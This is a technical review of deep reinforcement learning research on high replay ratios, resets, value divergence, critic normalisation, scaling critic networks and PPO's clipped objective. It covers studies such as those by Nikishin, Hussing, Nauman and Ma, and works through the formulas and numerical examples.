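Nikishin and colleagues attribute the harm from extra updates to the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. To exaggerate the effect, they let a SAC agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training at one update per step. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Penalising large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

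They then tested whether a failing agent's data were good enough to learn from. On the same robot, SAC did badly with nine updates per step, but a newly initialised copy given its replay buffer improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. This is good evidence that the failed agent had collected useful experience but could not learn from it. However, the copy also added its own experience, and because it started with a large buffer, it never trained intensively on just a few transitions. The test also does not distinguish between the other two explanations, because a new network has neither worn-out weights nor inflated value estimates.

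It is less clear that early experience as such is the problem. Suppose the buffer discards nothing and training samples it uniformly, with batches of $B$ transitions and a replay ratio of $R$. By step $T$, training has drawn a transition from step $t$ about

$$R\,B\,\ln(T/t)$$

times. After a million steps, a transition from step 1,000 has had ten times as many draws as one from step 500,000. But $R$ multiplies both counts, so a higher ratio does not tilt the balance any further toward early data. It does increase the number of updates that the agent makes while its buffer is nearly empty.

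As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose re-initialising some or all of the layers at intervals while keeping the buffer. For SAC, they reset every layer. For SPR, an agent designed to learn Atari games in 100,000 steps, they reset only the final layer, which raised the interquartile mean score from 0.380 to 0.478 on a scale where a human player scores 1. Resetting the whole SPR network clearly hurt performance, probably because features for screen images take longer to relearn. Emptying the buffer at each reset made an agent start almost from scratch.

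Ordinary remedies for overfitting did worse than resets, and worse than no remedy at all. SAC's best interquartile mean was 501 with no remedy, 656 with resets, 412 with a penalty on large weights, and 219 with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The low scores may be partly due to strong settings, since the dropout rates were 10% and 50%.

### How far resets let the ratio rise

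Agents designed with resets can benefit from many more updates. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) trained modified versions of SAC and SPR with about ten times the usual number of updates, and performance improved significantly on the Control Suite and Atari.

D'Oro and colleagues' explanation is that the network loses some of its ability to learn and generalise with every update, so an agent that makes more updates per step needs more frequent resets. One version of their SAC agent, in the software library nnabla-rl, resets by default after every 2.56 million updates. That is every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step, and every 20,000 steps at 128.

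Resets can't be too frequent, because the agent needs time between them to relearn its task and collect experience with a competent policy. Performance also drops briefly after each reset, which would be a serious drawback on a machine that has to keep working. The gains from resetting don't show what caused the problem, because a reset removes whatever has gone wrong in the weights, including value estimates that have diverged.

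### Diverging values

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the experiment with heavy early training and looked at the value estimates. Their agent had to spin an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 random transitions, updated SAC on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times, and then trained it as usual. Many of these agents eventually learned, but those given more early updates took longer to start learning.

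During the early updates, the critic's estimates for the recorded transitions grew enormously. Overfitting does not easily explain this, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on the data it has seen. Changing data cannot have caused the growth either, because the data stayed the same during this phase.

Hussing and colleagues suspected that the divergence came from actions that were absent from the data. SAC's actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and with so few transitions it easily ends up choosing some that the agent has never tried. The critic overestimates the values of these actions, and the overestimates then enter its targets. When Hussing and colleagues penalised the actor for departing from the recorded actions, the estimates diverged much less, though they still grew. The researchers also think that Adam's running averages of past gradients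 keep pushing the estimates upward, but their evidence for this is preliminary. SAC already computes its targets from the lower of two critics' estimates, which reduces the upward bias from favouring highly rated actions, but this did not stop the divergence.

In some agents, the estimates later crashed from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the features fell at the same time. Some of these agents recovered, but others stayed stuck. Divergence may therefore have caused the loss of plasticity in these runs, and it is one possible explanation for why Nikishin and colleagues' agents never recovered.

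Estimates also diverged in ordinary training. When an agent learned to make a humanoid run with 32 updates per step, they diverged at arbitrary points, not only near the start, which is hard to explain if early experience plays a special role. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) also found average estimates far above the largest possible return when it raised the replay ratio of several Q-learning agents, although the highest ratio it tried was only 2.

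To limit the estimates, Hussing and colleagues scaled the features $\phi$ in the critic's last hidden layer to length one:

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\frac{\phi(s,a)}{\|\phi(s,a)\|}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |Q(s,a)| \le \|w\|.$$

The earlier layers can no longer inflate the estimates, so large estimates now require large weights $w$ in the output layer. With this change, the estimates stayed at a realistic size through 100,000 early updates, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. If the updates alone had damaged the network's ability to learn, the agent should have struggled here too. However, normalisation may itself protect plasticity. A better control would train the original network for the same number of updates on actual returns, without bootstrapping, and then test whether it could still learn.

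### What remains once the critic is normalised

Normalising the critic removed most of the damage but not all. Hussing and colleagues compared agents on 15 Control Suite tasks. Without resets, the normalised agent making 8 updates per step did about as well on average as a standard agent making 32 updates per step with resets. When the normalised agent also made 32 updates per step, its performance fell slightly. Resetting only its actor recovered a good part of the loss, and resetting both networks gave the best average results. Some of the remaining problem therefore seems to lie in the actor, which was not normalised.

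In an earlier study, *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) also normalised the critic's last-layer features, so their results concern failures that remain after normalisation. They concentrated on a swimming fish task, where high update ratios did the most harm, and trained SAC with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step.

Li and colleagues first trained every agent on the same recording of a successful agent's experience, in its original order. High update-to-data ratios still hurt performance, so poor data collection cannot be the only cause. They then shuffled the recording so that the mix of data no longer changed during training. High ratios hurt performance again, but shuffling does not stop the targets from moving.

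They also compared the critic's estimates for the policy's actions with those for the recorded actions. If overestimating actions outside the data had caused the drop in performance, this gap should have widened as performance fell. It widened on some tasks but stayed much the same on the fish task.

On the fish task, the measure that did rise was the TD error on transitions held back from training. With 3 and 9 updates per step, training error fell while held-out error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. At 20 updates, the training error no longer followed this pattern, so overfitting may not fully explain the results even on this task.

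Li and colleagues compared the measures by using each one to pick one of the four ratios, then ranking that ratio's agent by its return. The best rank is 1, and picking at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Measure used to choose | Swimming fish | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between policy's and recorded actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Bias against actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| TD error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
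| TD error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Held-out error was clearly the best guide on the fish task, but its advantage across the seven tasks combined was small, with standard errors of about 0.05.

There is better evidence that the measure is useful in practice. Li and colleagues trained several agents on a shared buffer, each with a different remedy for overfitting, and used held-out error to choose which agent should act. Over 13 tasks, this approach had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single remedy. It failed on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. The remedies included dropout at rates of 1% and 3%, combined with layer normalisation. These rates are much lower than those Nikishin and colleagues used, which may explain why dropout looked more useful in this study than in theirs.

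Li and colleagues are careful about calling the problem overfitting, because held-out error can also rise when the targets are bad, which could happen if the agent overestimates the value of actions outside the data. The result does show that controlling the size of the value estimates is not always enough.

### Comparing the remedies

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They grouped nine additions to SAC by the problem each was meant to solve. Three adjust the critic's targets to counter overestimation, three constrain the network (layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and weight decay), and three, including resets, are meant to preserve plasticity. Choosing one or none from each group gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ agents. They tested each agent on seven Control Suite tasks and seven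 robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, at both 2 and 16 updates per step.

The general network and plasticity remedies mostly worked better than adjustments to the critic's targets. Adding a target adjustment to an agent that already had a general network or plasticity remedy often made the agent worse. At the high ratio, resets were the most reliable single addition across the two benchmarks.

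The measurements complicate the view that the network is at fault, which these results seem to support. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Resets changed the measures of overestimation and overfitting as well as those of plasticity, often by more than the specialised remedies did. They also did far better than the other two plasticity remedies, a different activation function and an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss. If lost plasticity were the only problem, we would expect those two to help more. A remedy's group is therefore a poor guide to which problems it fixes.

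Nauman and colleagues also found that agents with high overestimation or low plasticity tended to score badly, though the pattern varied greatly between tasks. These correlations do not show which problem came first.

### Later evidence and differences between tasks

Research since then has mostly moved away from early overfitting as an explanation. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a shift toward measurable causes such as dead units, growing weights and falling rank. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that one agent trained reliably at 5 updates per step without resets by combining batch normalisation with a limit on weight size, which keeps the effective learning rate steady. This supports the view that the network's optimisation plays a role, at least at moderate ratios, although batch normalisation also restrains the features the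 critic uses to compute its estimates.

The 2026 noise experiments by Bordne and Biedenkapp come closest to showing whether value divergence or plasticity loss causes the harm. The choice of remedy mattered more on the four-legged robot, where values diverged, than on the humanoid, where they did not. Resets alone beat resets combined with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise. With the combination, the critic kept losing some plasticity after each reset, while with resets alone this loss became negligible in later cycles. If layer normalisation had fixed the whole problem by controlling the values, the loss should not have continued. But the study covers only three tasks with five runs each, and under action noise the combination did better than resets alone. Nauman and colleagues had also found the combination exceptionally good on the Control Suite without added noise.

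For SAC on simulated robots, value divergence is the best-supported cause of severe failure at high replay ratios. This favours the bootstrapping explanation, although the network's architecture largely determines whether the errors grow. The agent's control over its data matters more because it lets the agent correct overestimated values than because it can lead the agent to collect bad experience.

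The case is strongest on the Control Suite's simulated dogs, which have many joints and are unusually hard to control. Hussing and colleagues found that standard SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour. Resets don't help when an agent earns almost no reward before the next reset. With a normalised critic, SAC performed very well at just one update per step. At 8 updates per step, the normalised agent with resets matched TD-MPC2, a strong method that learns a model of the task and plans with it.

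On the hopping robot, standard SAC with resets beat the normalised agent. Hussing and colleagues suspected that taking the lower of two value estimates had made the normalised agent's critic too pessimistic. When they used a single critic, the normalised agent outperformed the one with resets, but the same change made learning unstable on some other tasks.

Robot-arm tasks need a different remedy. Layer normalisation, which Nauman and colleagues found essential on the dog tasks, performed very poorly on MetaWorld. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, helped considerably, especially at 16 updates per step. Gradients on these tasks were orders of magnitude larger at the high ratio, so growth inside the network may matter more there than on the dog tasks.

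Resets also fix some failures that inflated values cannot explain. Nikishin and colleagues describe an agent that learned from camera images to swing up a pole on a cart and was rewarded only for success. It reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded episodes, but its critic had collapsed to a trivial solution and learned nothing from them. After resets, the same kind of agent learned a nearly optimal policy.

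## Whether larger networks help

One can use extra computation to train a larger network as well as to make more updates. Larger networks usually improve results in supervised learning, but in value-based RL, where the policy comes from learned value estimates, they often made agents worse, so networks stayed small. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical size at two to five layers for agents that receive measurements such as joint angles instead of images. The difference from supervised learning could come from TD learning, in which case better architecture would not remove it. It could also arise because RL kept using plain stacks of layers long after supervised learning had moved on to better designs.

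The older evidence was mixed. Larger networks scored higher in the 2018 Atari experiments on the deadly triad, but extra depth hurt the passive agents in the 2021 tandem experiment. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) cites results from 2021 onwards to support its statement that enlarging a network without other changes often caused divergence.

### Normalised networks with residual connections

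A residual connection adds a block's input to its output,

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i),$$

so the block only has to learn a correction. This also helps gradients reach the early layers. Suppose each layer of a plain network halves the gradient on its way back. After 16 layers, only about 0.0015% of it is left. With residual connections, part of the gradient passes around each block undiminished.

BRO combines residual connections with layer normalisation after every dense layer (one in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer). According to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), its critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as an ordinary SAC model. In comparisons with plain networks and with spectrally normalised residual networks, the best results required both BRO's architecture and the rest of its algorithm, which includes ten updates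 per step, weight decay, resets and more optimistic exploration. BRO's success therefore doesn't show how much size alone helps.

SimBa changes only the network. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network that first rescales each input using a running mean and variance, so that no single measurement dominates. It then applies layer normalisation inside each residual block and again after the last one. A shortcut lets the unmodified input pass straight through the blocks. This gives the network a bias toward simple functions and is meant to stop a very large network from overfitting. BRO normalises the input before the shortcut begins. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two arrangements in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found SimBa's consistently better, especially in larger networks.

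SimbaV2, introduced in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scales both features and weights to length one. A unit with input $x$ and weights $w$ then computes

$$y = s\cdot\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|\,\|x\|} = s\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two and $s$ is a learned scale. Since the weights can't grow, the effective learning rate no longer falls for that reason. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards and changes the critic's loss.

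Using some form of normalisation may matter more than which form is used. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots to make small corrections to a frozen policy, and found that layer normalisation and hyperspherical normalisation sped up learning by similar amounts. But the difficulty there was that the critic's estimates barely responded to such small corrections, which is a different problem from training a large network.

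### Value learning as classification

SimbaV2's new loss treats value learning as classification. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) tested this idea on Atari, chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation.

Suppose the fixed values are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the TD target is 3.3. The simplest construction, called two-hot, puts a probability of 0.7 on 3 and 0.3 on 4, which average to 3.3. A smoother one, HL-Gauss, centres a normal distribution on 3.3 and gives each whole number the area within half a unit of it. With a standard deviation of 0.75, the target becomes

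| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

with almost nothing elsewhere. Training then minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$ between these target probabilities $q_i$ and the critic's own $p_i$.

The gradient of a squared error grows in proportion to the error. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each score that the network converts into a probability is $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $q_i$ is the target probability. This difference lies between $-1$ and 1, so a very wrong target can't cause a correspondingly large update at the output.

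In a 2025 review, Ma and colleagues report that classification substantially improved performance and scalability in several domains. This is evidence against squared-error regression, but it provides little evidence about bootstrapping, because the training target still contains the critic's estimate of the next state. Part of the gain may also come from limiting the estimates. If the categories stand for values from 0 to 10, the critic's estimate is an average of those values and can't exceed 10. Hussing and colleagues had already shown that limiting the critic's estimates prevents much of the harm from extra updates.

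### Experts, pruning and sparse training

Other remedies change which weights the network uses. A mixture of experts replaces a layer with several smaller networks and a learned router that sets how much of the input goes to each. In a "soft" mixture, every expert receives a weighted blend of the inputs. Ma and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which adding a soft mixture let value-based agents benefit from more parameters.

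Pruning removes weights altogether. In another 2024 study that Ma and colleagues describe, gradually pruning the smallest weights of a large network improved value-based agents as their networks grew wider, but the method did not carry over to actor-critic algorithms. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that deleting randomly chosen weights before training starts, and never restoring them, reduces both plasticity loss and interference between gradients in large networks.

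The gradient kernel suggests one reason why a large network does better after losing many of its weights. If each unit has fewer connections, two inputs may share fewer weights, so training on one may disturb the other less. The same could be true of a mixture of experts, if the experts specialise. This remains a conjecture, since lower interference could also result from healthier training.

### Scaling the encoder, critic and actor separately

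The 2025 experiments by Ma and colleagues come closest to testing whether TD learning is the bottleneck. They used MR.Q, an agent whose three networks learn in different ways. The encoder turns observations into features and learns by predicting the next reward, whether the episode will end, and its own encoding of the next state. The critic learns from these features by TD, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

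Ma and colleagues enlarged one network at a time, multiplying its width and depth by 3 and then by 5. They tried six architectures, with and without layer normalisation and residual connections, and with either ReLU or ELU units (ELU, unlike ReLU, passes a gradient when its input is negative). They used two tasks, making a simulated dog run and making a simulated humanoid run, with eight training runs per setting.

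They also compared five ways of training. Dense training uses all the weights. Static sparse training deletes a random 60% of them at the start, mostly from the wide layers. Dynamic sparse training also keeps 40% of the weights active, but periodically replaces the smallest ones with the same number of unused connections that have the largest gradients. One of the last two methods gradually makes the network sparser, and the other gradually makes it denser.

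| Network | Parameters (millions) | Large dense networks | Best training method at large sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2, 37, 154 | Scaled well with normalisation, ELU and residual connections | Dense |
| Critic | 3, 33, 139 | Got much worse in most architectures; collapsed without residual connections | Dynamic sparse |
| Actor | 1.3, 16, 69 | Collapsed without residual connections | Static sparse |

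At 3 million parameters, the critic's architecture and training method made little difference, except that layer normalisation helped. Problems appeared at 33 and 139 million parameters. At those sizes the critic received features from a strong 37-million-parameter encoder, so poor features are an unlikely cause. Ma and colleagues conclude that even the best architecture could not overcome the scaling barrier for dense critics on its own.

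Measurements inside the 139-million-parameter critics suggest that dormant units and collapsed effective rank are separate faults. Dynamic training reduced the share of dormant units. Sparsity raised the effective rank, but only in networks with residual connections. Without those connections, the rank collapsed even in critics with few dormant units.

Fewer weights can't easily explain why sparse critics did better. At 60% sparsity, the largest critic still has about 56 million active weights, more than the 33 million in dense critics that already performed poorly.

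The contrast between the encoder and the critic is the best evidence here that TD learning limits how far networks can scale. The same architectures and methods were available for both, but only the encoder scaled with ordinary dense training. The encoder's targets also include its own encoding of the next state, so a network can evidently scale even when it is trained partly on its own outputs. The encoder may scale more easily than the critic because its other targets, the rewards and episode endings, come directly from the environment.

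However, the comparison changes more than the type of learning. The encoder's listed learning rate is 0.0001 and the critic's is 0.0003, and the study adjusts only width and depth when it enlarges them. A large critic might need smaller steps. The plainest architectures also failed in networks that do not learn by TD. Encoders without layer normalisation could not learn even at the default size, and large actors without residual connections collapsed, although an actor depends on its critic for gradients. A cleaner test would train the same 139-million-parameter critic on actual returns and change nothing else.

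Ma and colleagues then combined the best method for each network in an agent with 362 million parameters. At this size the original MR.Q failed completely. Residual connections prevented the collapse, and choosing a training method for each network then improved performance considerably. The same recipe also worked for SAC and DDPG (an older actor-critic algorithm), while enlarging their SimBa networks with ordinary dense connections made both algorithms perform worse. In SAC with 207 million parameters, dynamic training helped the critic but harmed the actor, which seems to need a fixed set of connections.

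### A thousand layers without TD targets

If TD learning makes depth hard to use, a method without it should be able to train much deeper networks. Wang and colleagues used contrastive RL, in which an agent learns to reach goals by predicting which states follow from its actions. The critic has two networks, one that encodes a state and action as a vector $\phi(s,a)$ and one that encodes a goal as a vector $\psi(g)$. It measures the similarity of the two vectors as their negative distance, $f = -\|\phi(s,a)-\psi(g)\|$.

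For each state and action, training takes one state that came later in the same episode, $g_+$, and several from other episodes. The critic has to pick out the true one, with the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g_+)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}.$$

Suppose the true future state is at a distance of 0.5 and two others are each at 2. The critic gives the true state a probability of $e^{-0.5}/(e^{-0.5}+2e^{-2}) \approx 0.69$, so the loss is 0.37. The correct answer comes from the recorded episode, never from the critic's own estimates.

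Wang and colleagues used residual connections, layer normalisation and the smooth Swish activation, and increased the depth of the actor and both critic networks together. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing, easy | 308 ± 33 | 762 ± 30 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 ± 20 | 441 ± 25 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 ± 8 | 387 ± 21 |
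| Humanoid | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 59 ± 21 |

Scores often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid with a four-layer network threw itself toward the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. On one humanoid maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers, although Wang and colleagues had to keep the actor at 512 because its loss exploded at greater depths. SAC and TD3 did not benefit from more than four layers, even when they relabelled past experience with goals the agent had actually reached. The deep contrastive agents beat every other method on eight of ten tasks, but SAC was competitive on two humanoid mazes.

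The contrastive loss removes both bootstrapping and regression, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that TD learning is what prevents deep networks from working. Wang and colleagues themselves relate their results to the success of classification, and their loss is a form of classification.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tests whether agents can combine parts of routes they have seen into new ones. Larger critics narrowed the performance gap between training and test tasks, both for methods that use TD and for those that use actual returns. The three methods that gained the most were contrastive RL, C-learning, and a version of DQN trained on actual returns. C-learning uses TD but trains its critic as a classifier, so bootstrapping does not by itself prevent a network from benefiting from size.

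Avoiding TD is also not enough to make larger networks help. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive RL on recorded data, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two of three tasks and helped slightly on the third. The loss was the same and still involved no bootstrapping. Greater depth also did not help plain imitation of recorded behaviour, which does not use TD.

One reason for the difference may be that a deep agent finds better data. Wang and colleagues had one agent, the collector, fill a replay buffer while a shallow and a deep learner trained on it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did about equally badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helps an agent both produce varied experience and learn from it, which fits the view that deep RL's behaviour depends on the agent's control over its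 data.

Architecture also matters without TD. The deep contrastive networks performed much worse without layer normalisation, and replacing Swish with ReLU also reduced their performance. Adding SimbaV2's hyperspherical normalisation cut the training needed to reach a score of 400 on the humanoid task by 17% at 16 layers and by 25% at 32. These techniques evidently fix general problems of training deep networks, though they may also have effects specific to TD. The contrastive agents also made only one update per 40 steps of experience, far below the high replay ratios at which value estimates tend to diverge.

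### Predicting performance from smaller runs

In supervised learning, engineers can often predict a large network's error from small runs. TD learning had a reputation for being too erratic for this. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested that reputation with three algorithms on 12 simulated tasks. They kept network size fixed and changed the replay ratio $\sigma$. The number of environment steps needed to reach a chosen return followed

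$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where the constants depend on the task and the chosen return. Suppose $D_{\min}$ is 100,000 steps, the second term is 200,000 at one update per step, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Four updates per step would halve the second term and reduce the total from 300,000 steps to 200,000. But the number of updates would rise from 300,000 to 800,000, so the agent saves experience at the cost of computation.

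The formula works only if other settings change too. Rybkin and colleagues found that higher replay ratios need smaller batches and lower learning rates, and they fitted a power law to each. They explain that smaller batches protect against overfitting and lower learning rates protect against plasticity loss. The usual practice of tuning these settings at one ratio and reusing them at others gave worse results. That practice may account for some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to high ratios.

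Rybkin and colleagues tested how far the formulas extrapolate by fitting them without the two largest budgets, then predicting the best ratio for those two. The predictions held up well. However, the fits cover about a 16-fold range of replay ratios, and they leave tests over several orders of magnitude of computation to future work.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues added network size. They trained BRO and SimbaV2 at widths from 256 to 4,096 units, with 1 to 8 updates per step and batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions. The data requirement became

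$$D(\sigma, N) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

for a network with $N$ parameters. Averaged over four tasks, the formula was off by 10.0% on the settings used to fit it, 14.9% on settings between them and 18.0% on settings beyond them. Putting all extra computation into more updates required 26% more data on average than dividing it well between updates and network size. Putting it all into a larger network required only 11% more. On these tasks, then, a larger critic was usually the better use of extra computation.

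However, this formula can't represent a network that is too large, because its last term always shrinks as $N$ grows. A good fit shows that the tested critics had not reached the size at which growth hurts performance. These critics were not small, since two layers with 4,096 inputs and outputs have nearly 34 million weights, about as many as the dense critics that deteriorated in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The results may conflict because Fu, Rybkin and colleagues did not increase depth, or because BRO and SimbaV2 use stronger regularisation.

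### Why small networks need small batches

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues also found that the best batch size depends on network size. For the narrowest critics, larger batches reduced the TD error on training data but often increased it on transitions held back from training, an effect the researchers call TD-overfitting. Wide critics could use much larger batches before this happened. TD-overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, since the larger networks had lower errors on both kinds of data.

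Their explanation is that a small network has to use the same features for many different states, so fitting some transitions changes its values for other states. Those changed values then enter the next targets. A large batch gives a more accurate gradient, which moves the network more directly toward its current targets. The noisier gradient from a small batch follows bad targets less closely.

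They tested this with a passive critic, which learned to predict the main critic's targets but did not influence them. When the main critic was narrow, the passive critic had a high held-out error regardless of its width. When the main critic had 2,048 units per layer, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 could match its targets quite well. So the error depended more on the width of the network producing the targets than on the width of the one learning them.

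The largest usable batch followed

$$B(\sigma, N) \approx \frac{a_B}{\sigma^{\alpha_B}}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + b_B N^{-\beta_B}}.$$

Suppose $\beta_B = 1$ and $b_B N^{-\beta_B}$ equals 3 for a small network. The best batch size for that network is then a quarter of the limit for very large networks at the same replay ratio. It rises to 77% of that limit for a network ten times larger, and to 97% for one a hundred times larger. A higher replay ratio lowers the limit for networks of every size.

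At 8 updates per step, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes. The formula for predicting it had an average error of 49%, slightly below the 55% of a simpler formula, but the exact batch size matters little. Batches between a quarter and a half of the predicted size needed 26% more data, and batches 8 to 16 times too large needed 30% more.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues consider TD-overfitting unique to TD learning. The passive critic result supports this view, but network size and batch size are also linked outside TD learning. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches helped only their deeper contrastive networks. The reason may be different there, because a larger batch in contrastive learning also gives the critic more negative examples.

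### How much of the gap remains

Much of the old gap came from poor architecture. With normalisation and residual connections, value-based agents now benefit from critics many times larger than before, at least when the networks are made wider and the tasks are simulated robot control. Deep networks trained without TD need the same fixes, so the earlier failures of plain networks are weak evidence against TD itself.

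Results from 2026 extend the progress but do not settle the question. *TQL* (2026) reports that transformers used as value functions fail badly when simply made larger. Preventing a collapse in their attention, the mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other, allowed performance to rise with size, while earlier methods got worse. Here again, a repairable fault inside the network caused a large part of the scaling problem. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, however, argues that BRO and SimbaV2 have not fully solved overfitting and instability in critics that learn from replay.

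The effect most clearly specific to TD learning is that a network's errors reappear in its targets. A small supervised network fits its labels less well but doesn't change them, whereas a small critic also produces worse targets. Larger networks therefore have an advantage in TD learning that they don't have in supervised learning, provided they train stably.

Training is still hardest to keep stable when networks are made deeper. BRO and SimBa gained mainly from wider networks, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues, SAC and TD3 did not benefit from more than four layers. Nobody has yet shown a critic trained by TD regression that keeps improving as its depth grows to hundreds of layers.

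## Whether the problems remain when the policy is trained directly

Policy-gradient methods don't need TD learning, because an agent can adjust its policy using returns it has just collected. If bootstrapping causes the training problems, most of them should disappear with these methods, and any that remain should start in the critic.

The other two explanations predict that the problems will remain. Each new batch of experience brings new states and new estimates of which actions were good, so the policy network still trains on changing targets and should lose plasticity. The agent's policy also still determines what data it trains on. Acting on its latest policy lets the agent correct mistakes quickly, but if the policy suddenly gets worse, the agent has no buffer of older, better experience to learn from.

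The test is not a clean one, because most implementations keep a critic to reduce noise. The agent compares each return with the value the critic expected, and the difference estimates the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The usual estimator averages over returns of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra real reward. Suppose the critic's estimates are too high by 1 in every state of a long episode. Its next targets are then too high by

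$$\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

which is 0.83 for the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, compared with 0.99 for one-step TD. If the critic fits its targets exactly, ten rounds reduce the error to 0.16, whereas one-step TD would leave it at 0.90. Bootstrapping is therefore much weaker here, but only $\lambda = 1$ removes it.

### How PPO limits its updates

Most of the evidence concerns proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used policy-gradient algorithm. A PPO agent collects a batch with its current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, makes several passes over it in small pieces, then discards it and collects another. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used batches of 2,048 steps and made ten passes over each.

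After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO therefore tracks the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

and maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the sample contributes no gradient. For a negative advantage, the gradient disappears once the ratio falls below 0.8.

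Clipping works on one sample at a time, but the action probabilities in all the samples depend on the same network weights. Suppose the corridor robot's policy has a single weight $w$, and the robot moves right with probability $1/(1+e^{-w\phi(s)})$, where the feature $\phi$ is 1 for cell C and 2 for cell D. At $w = 0$ it moves right half the time in both cells. The batch contains one move to the right from each cell, both with positive advantages, so small gradient steps raise $w$.

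At $w = 0.203$, the probability of moving right from D reaches 0.6 and its ratio reaches 1.2, so the sample from D stops contributing. But the probability in C is only 0.55, so the sample from C alone keeps increasing $w$ until $w$ reaches 0.405. The probability of moving right from D is then 0.69. Its ratio is 1.38, so it has changed by nearly twice as much as intended. With a separate weight for each cell, both probabilities would have stopped at 0.6.

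### Noisy gradients and a misleading objective

Ilyas and colleagues checked how well policy-gradient training matches its theory. They trained simulated walking robots with PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which limits the average change in the policy's action probabilities. On the humanoid, they approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the usual number. The estimates pointed only roughly in the right direction, and some had zero or negative correlation with the true gradient. The estimates were worse on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving.

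Very noisy gradients can still produce steady progress. If the noise in each estimate is ten times as large as the signal, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.1. Averaging 100 independent estimates raises it to about 0.7, and taking many small steps has a similar effect. The result therefore explains slow and variable learning better than it explains collapse.

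A more worrying finding concerns the clipped objective, which is only a substitute for the real return. Early in training, changes to the weights that raised the objective usually raised the return too. Later, Ilyas and colleagues often found that steps which raised the objective lowered the return. When they used far more data, the two agreed much better for TRPO, but PPO's steps still led to lower returns, which sampling noise can't explain.

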